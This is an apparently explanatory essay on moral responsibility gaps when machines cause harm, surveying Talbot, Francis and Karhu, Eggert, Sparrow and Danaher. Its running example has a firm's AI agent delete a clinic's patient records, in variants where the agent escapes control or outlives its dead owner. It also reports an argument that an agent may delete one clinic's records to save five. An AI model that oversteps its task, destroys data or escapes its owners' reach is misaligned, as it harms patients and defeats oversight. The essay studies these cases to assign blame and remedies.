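*Robot Ethics 2.0*, a book review in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a chapter in which the philosophers Talbot, Jenkins and Purves start from the idea that machines can't do wrong. They conclude that an ethics for robots should be consequentialist, which means judging what robots do only by the results. But they also argue that it doesn't follow that humans, who are moral agents, may build such robots.

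Most people think a surgeon must not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. This rule limits what a moral agent may do to get a better result. If a machine isn't subject to such rules, a death it causes is a bad event but not a violation, and five deaths are worse than one. By this reasoning, an AI agent that could save five clinics' records only by deleting a sixth clinic's should do so, even if a technician who did the same would wrong the sixth clinic.

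Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, agree that these machines are not moral agents, but think it misleading to talk about what a machine "ought" to do. A toaster ought to toast bread, but only in the sense that it is defective if it doesn't. In that sense, a weapon ought to fire whenever it receives an authorised order, even at an innocent civilian, so the moral question is what people ought to build.

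Talbot and his co-authors suggest that people who program self-driving cars may often ignore constraints such as the one against killing, because a car will very rarely be in a situation where respecting someone's rights conflicts with getting the best result. Francis and Karhu reply that this works only for a single car. If each car has a 0.01% chance of meeting such a situation and a company sells 100,000 of them, the chance that none ever does is

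0.9999^100,000 ≈ 0.0045%

The company should expect about ten such situations. The same reply applies to a developer that sells thousands of copies of an agent.

Francis and Karhu still think people may sometimes program a machine to do what a human would be wrong to do. They imagine three patients with a disease that will kill two of them. A drug would save those two but kill the third. Once a doctor knows which patient would survive without the drug, giving it to all three means knowingly killing that patient. But if someone programs a medical robot to give the drug before anybody knows who that is, each patient's risk of death falls from 2/3 to 1/3, so each has a reason to agree. The firm in the server case can't offer the clinic's patients this justification, because its agent only increased their risk.

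Eggert worries that automating an act could make it permissible. Suppose pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people is wrong because of how the pusher treats him. A robot doesn't treat him as anything, so it might be permissible for the robot to push him and for us to put the robot on the bridge. Eggert suggests avoiding this result by looking at the victims' rights instead, for example by programming weapons never to kill civilians.

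A case involving an older machine shows why it helps to start from the victim. A landowner rigs a gun to fire at anyone who opens his shed, and it kills a child while the landowner is asleep. He has wronged the child by setting up the gun, even though the gun itself has no duties and can't do wrong.

### Handing over the decision

Eggert thinks people may commit a distinct wrong by giving moral decisions to a system that can't want to get them right. A moral agent can notice that something of moral importance is at stake, weigh it and care about the answer. She says this is also why we wouldn't appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge. But she sees no such objection to letting a machine sort recycling.

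The firm in the server case gave its agent a job much like sorting recycling. The work involved no moral decision until the agent found the patients' records. If the firm did wrong by delegating, it did so by giving the agent access to things that called for moral judgement.

A system that can't care about people may still harm fewer of them than humans would. Eggert thinks that, other things being equal, a world is better if victims can hold someone to account. But she says it would be "fetishistic" to prefer more harm just so that someone could be at fault for it.

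Sparrow is stricter, at least about war. He argues that the least we owe our enemies is that someone can be held responsible for the decision to kill them, and that otherwise we treat them like vermin. He also holds that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. Sparrow accepts that nobody may be responsible for some accidents, but he objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible. He makes the same complaint about anti-personnel mines, because nobody decides which people they will kill.

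On this view, a death for which nobody is responsible can still result from a wrong, the choice to use such a weapon. That is plausible for mines. But Sparrow accepts that an officer is responsible when a stray artillery shell kills a civilian, even though the relatives can learn only why the officer fired, not why this particular person died. An officer who deploys an autonomous weapon can likewise explain why it was used. Respect for the dead may therefore require someone to answer for using the weapon, as the careful lorry driver answers for the child's death, even if nobody is to blame.

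### Where the wrong is in each version

A firm that carelessly releases an agent on a shared network wrongs everyone it exposes to the danger, even clinics that lose no files. The Oxford Uehiro Centre describes a much more serious case, in which people knowingly train a weapon with rewards that encourage it to kill non-combatants. Those people have done wrong before the weapon kills anyone, and they are responsible for the war crimes if it does.

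In the server case, we can ask separately whether somebody did wrong at the time of the deletion and whether somebody did wrong earlier:

| Version | Wrong at the time of the deletion | Wrong in creating the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, engineer not looking | Yes, she neglected her duty to check | Perhaps, if the firm gave her too much to watch |
| Supervised, misleading label on her screen | No | Yes, if the developer or firm should have known the labels were unreliable |
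| Unsupervised | No | Yes, if the firm removed the screen without adding other safeguards |
| Out of reach, put there deliberately | No | Yes |
| Out of reach, escaped despite precautions and a prompt warning | No | No |
| Out of reach, owner has died | No | Yes, if he made no arrangements for shutting it down |

The patients can have a complaint about the deletion even in cases marked "No" in the middle column. If the firm wrongly put their records at risk and the agent then destroyed them, the patients can complain about the loss as well as the risk, just as the child's parents can complain about the shooting as well as the trap. They have no wrong to complain about only in the case where the agent escaped despite precautions.

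### What the victims can still claim

Even then, the patients may be entitled to compensation, an explanation, some form of apology and better protection in future.

Compensation doesn't require blame. Eggert lists several other grounds for it, such as having caused the harm, having benefited from an injustice or belonging to a community that shares such costs, so victims can still have a claim after the wrongdoer has died. But she points out that the principle that beneficiaries should pay usually applies to *unjust* benefits, and a careful firm may have been entitled to its profits from the agent. The better reason to make the firm pay may be that it, unlike the patients, chose to run the agent.

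According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), compensation law deals adequately with predictable harms such as dog bites, but less well with harms caused when a general-purpose AI does something nobody intended. A public insurance fund could pay for these harms, and for those caused by an agent with no owner to sue.

The patients may want an explanation of what happened, which an independent investigator can give them even if the agent's owner is dead. They may also want the people who released the agent to explain why they did so, and nobody else can do that.

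Apologising usually involves admitting fault, which a blameless firm can't honestly do. It can still say it is sorry that its agent destroyed the records, and this means more than sympathy from a stranger. If the firm has the agent write the apology, the patients get neither an admission of fault nor anyone's regret.

The claim to prevention doesn't depend on any past wrong. People who live near a fault line can demand safer buildings even though nobody caused the last earthquake. The patients can likewise ask the clinic to keep backups, the developer to fix the flaw and the government to regulate access to medical networks.

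### The demand for punishment

These remedies may not satisfy people who want somebody punished. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher argues that people naturally look for a culprit when they suffer harm. He expects that as robots cause more harm, people will look for someone to punish, but the robots won't deserve it and often their makers won't either. He calls this mismatch a retribution gap and thinks it is harder to fill than a gap in compensation. To show how strong the desire to punish is, he cites experiments in which people punished rule-breakers though it left them worse off, and the public demand after the 2008 financial crisis to punish individual bankers, not just their companies.

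Danaher accepts that someone who believes in deserved punishment need not see an injustice when no one is responsible for a harm, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. He worries about what people will do when they want to punish someone and can't. In his conclusion, as reproduced by Ethical Psychology, he warns of scapegoating and a loss of confidence in the rule of law, but also sees an opportunity for people who favour approaches to crime that aren't based on deserved punishment. He doesn't think we should satisfy the demand for punishment by punishing robots, partly because companies might then build humanlike robots to draw blame away from themselves.

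Scapegoating is a real danger, as the American mock jurors showed when they moved some of an AI's share of the fault to the victim. But people may want punishment less often than Danaher's argument assumes. In the experiment in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants judged an action wrong if the agent had foreseen the harm and not wrong if it hadn't. It made little difference whether the agent was a human, a company or a robot, or whether the harm occurred. This suggests that a public inquiry showing that nobody could have foreseen the harm might reduce the demand for punishment. The effect might be weaker among the patients themselves, since people who have lost something may judge more harshly than experiment participants.

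### Are some gaps welcome?

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Suppose a doctor can save only one of two patients. Whichever she chooses, she leaves a duty to the other unfulfilled, and she may feel guilty for years. People can cope by denying the conflict, making the choice and living with it, or delegating it. Delegating often just moves the burden to someone else, as when social media companies pay moderators to look at traumatic material so that users don't have to. A machine could make the decision without suffering from it. Danaher thinks we can gain this advantage only if we accept that nobody will be responsible for some of these choices, and that accepting this would also spare people unfair blame.

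He says this applies only to some cases. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, he is more concerned with moral responsibility than with legal liability, so victims could still be compensated even where he welcomes the fact that no one is to blame.

Eggert's account suggests the reply that some decisions *should* be difficult. The doctor's distress is partly a recognition of what the other patient lost, and a machine that feels no distress may not recognise this at all. There is also the practical problem that somebody has to decide whether the machine should consider the patients' ages, their chances of survival or how long they have waited, so the tragic choice moves from the doctor to whoever sets these rules. That could be an improvement, because a hospital committee can debate the rules in public and no doctor has to choose alone, but the committee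 is responsible for the rules it adopts.

The server case gives even less reason to welcome a responsibility gap, because the firm didn't face a tragic choice. It wanted to stop its disks from filling up and could have bought more.
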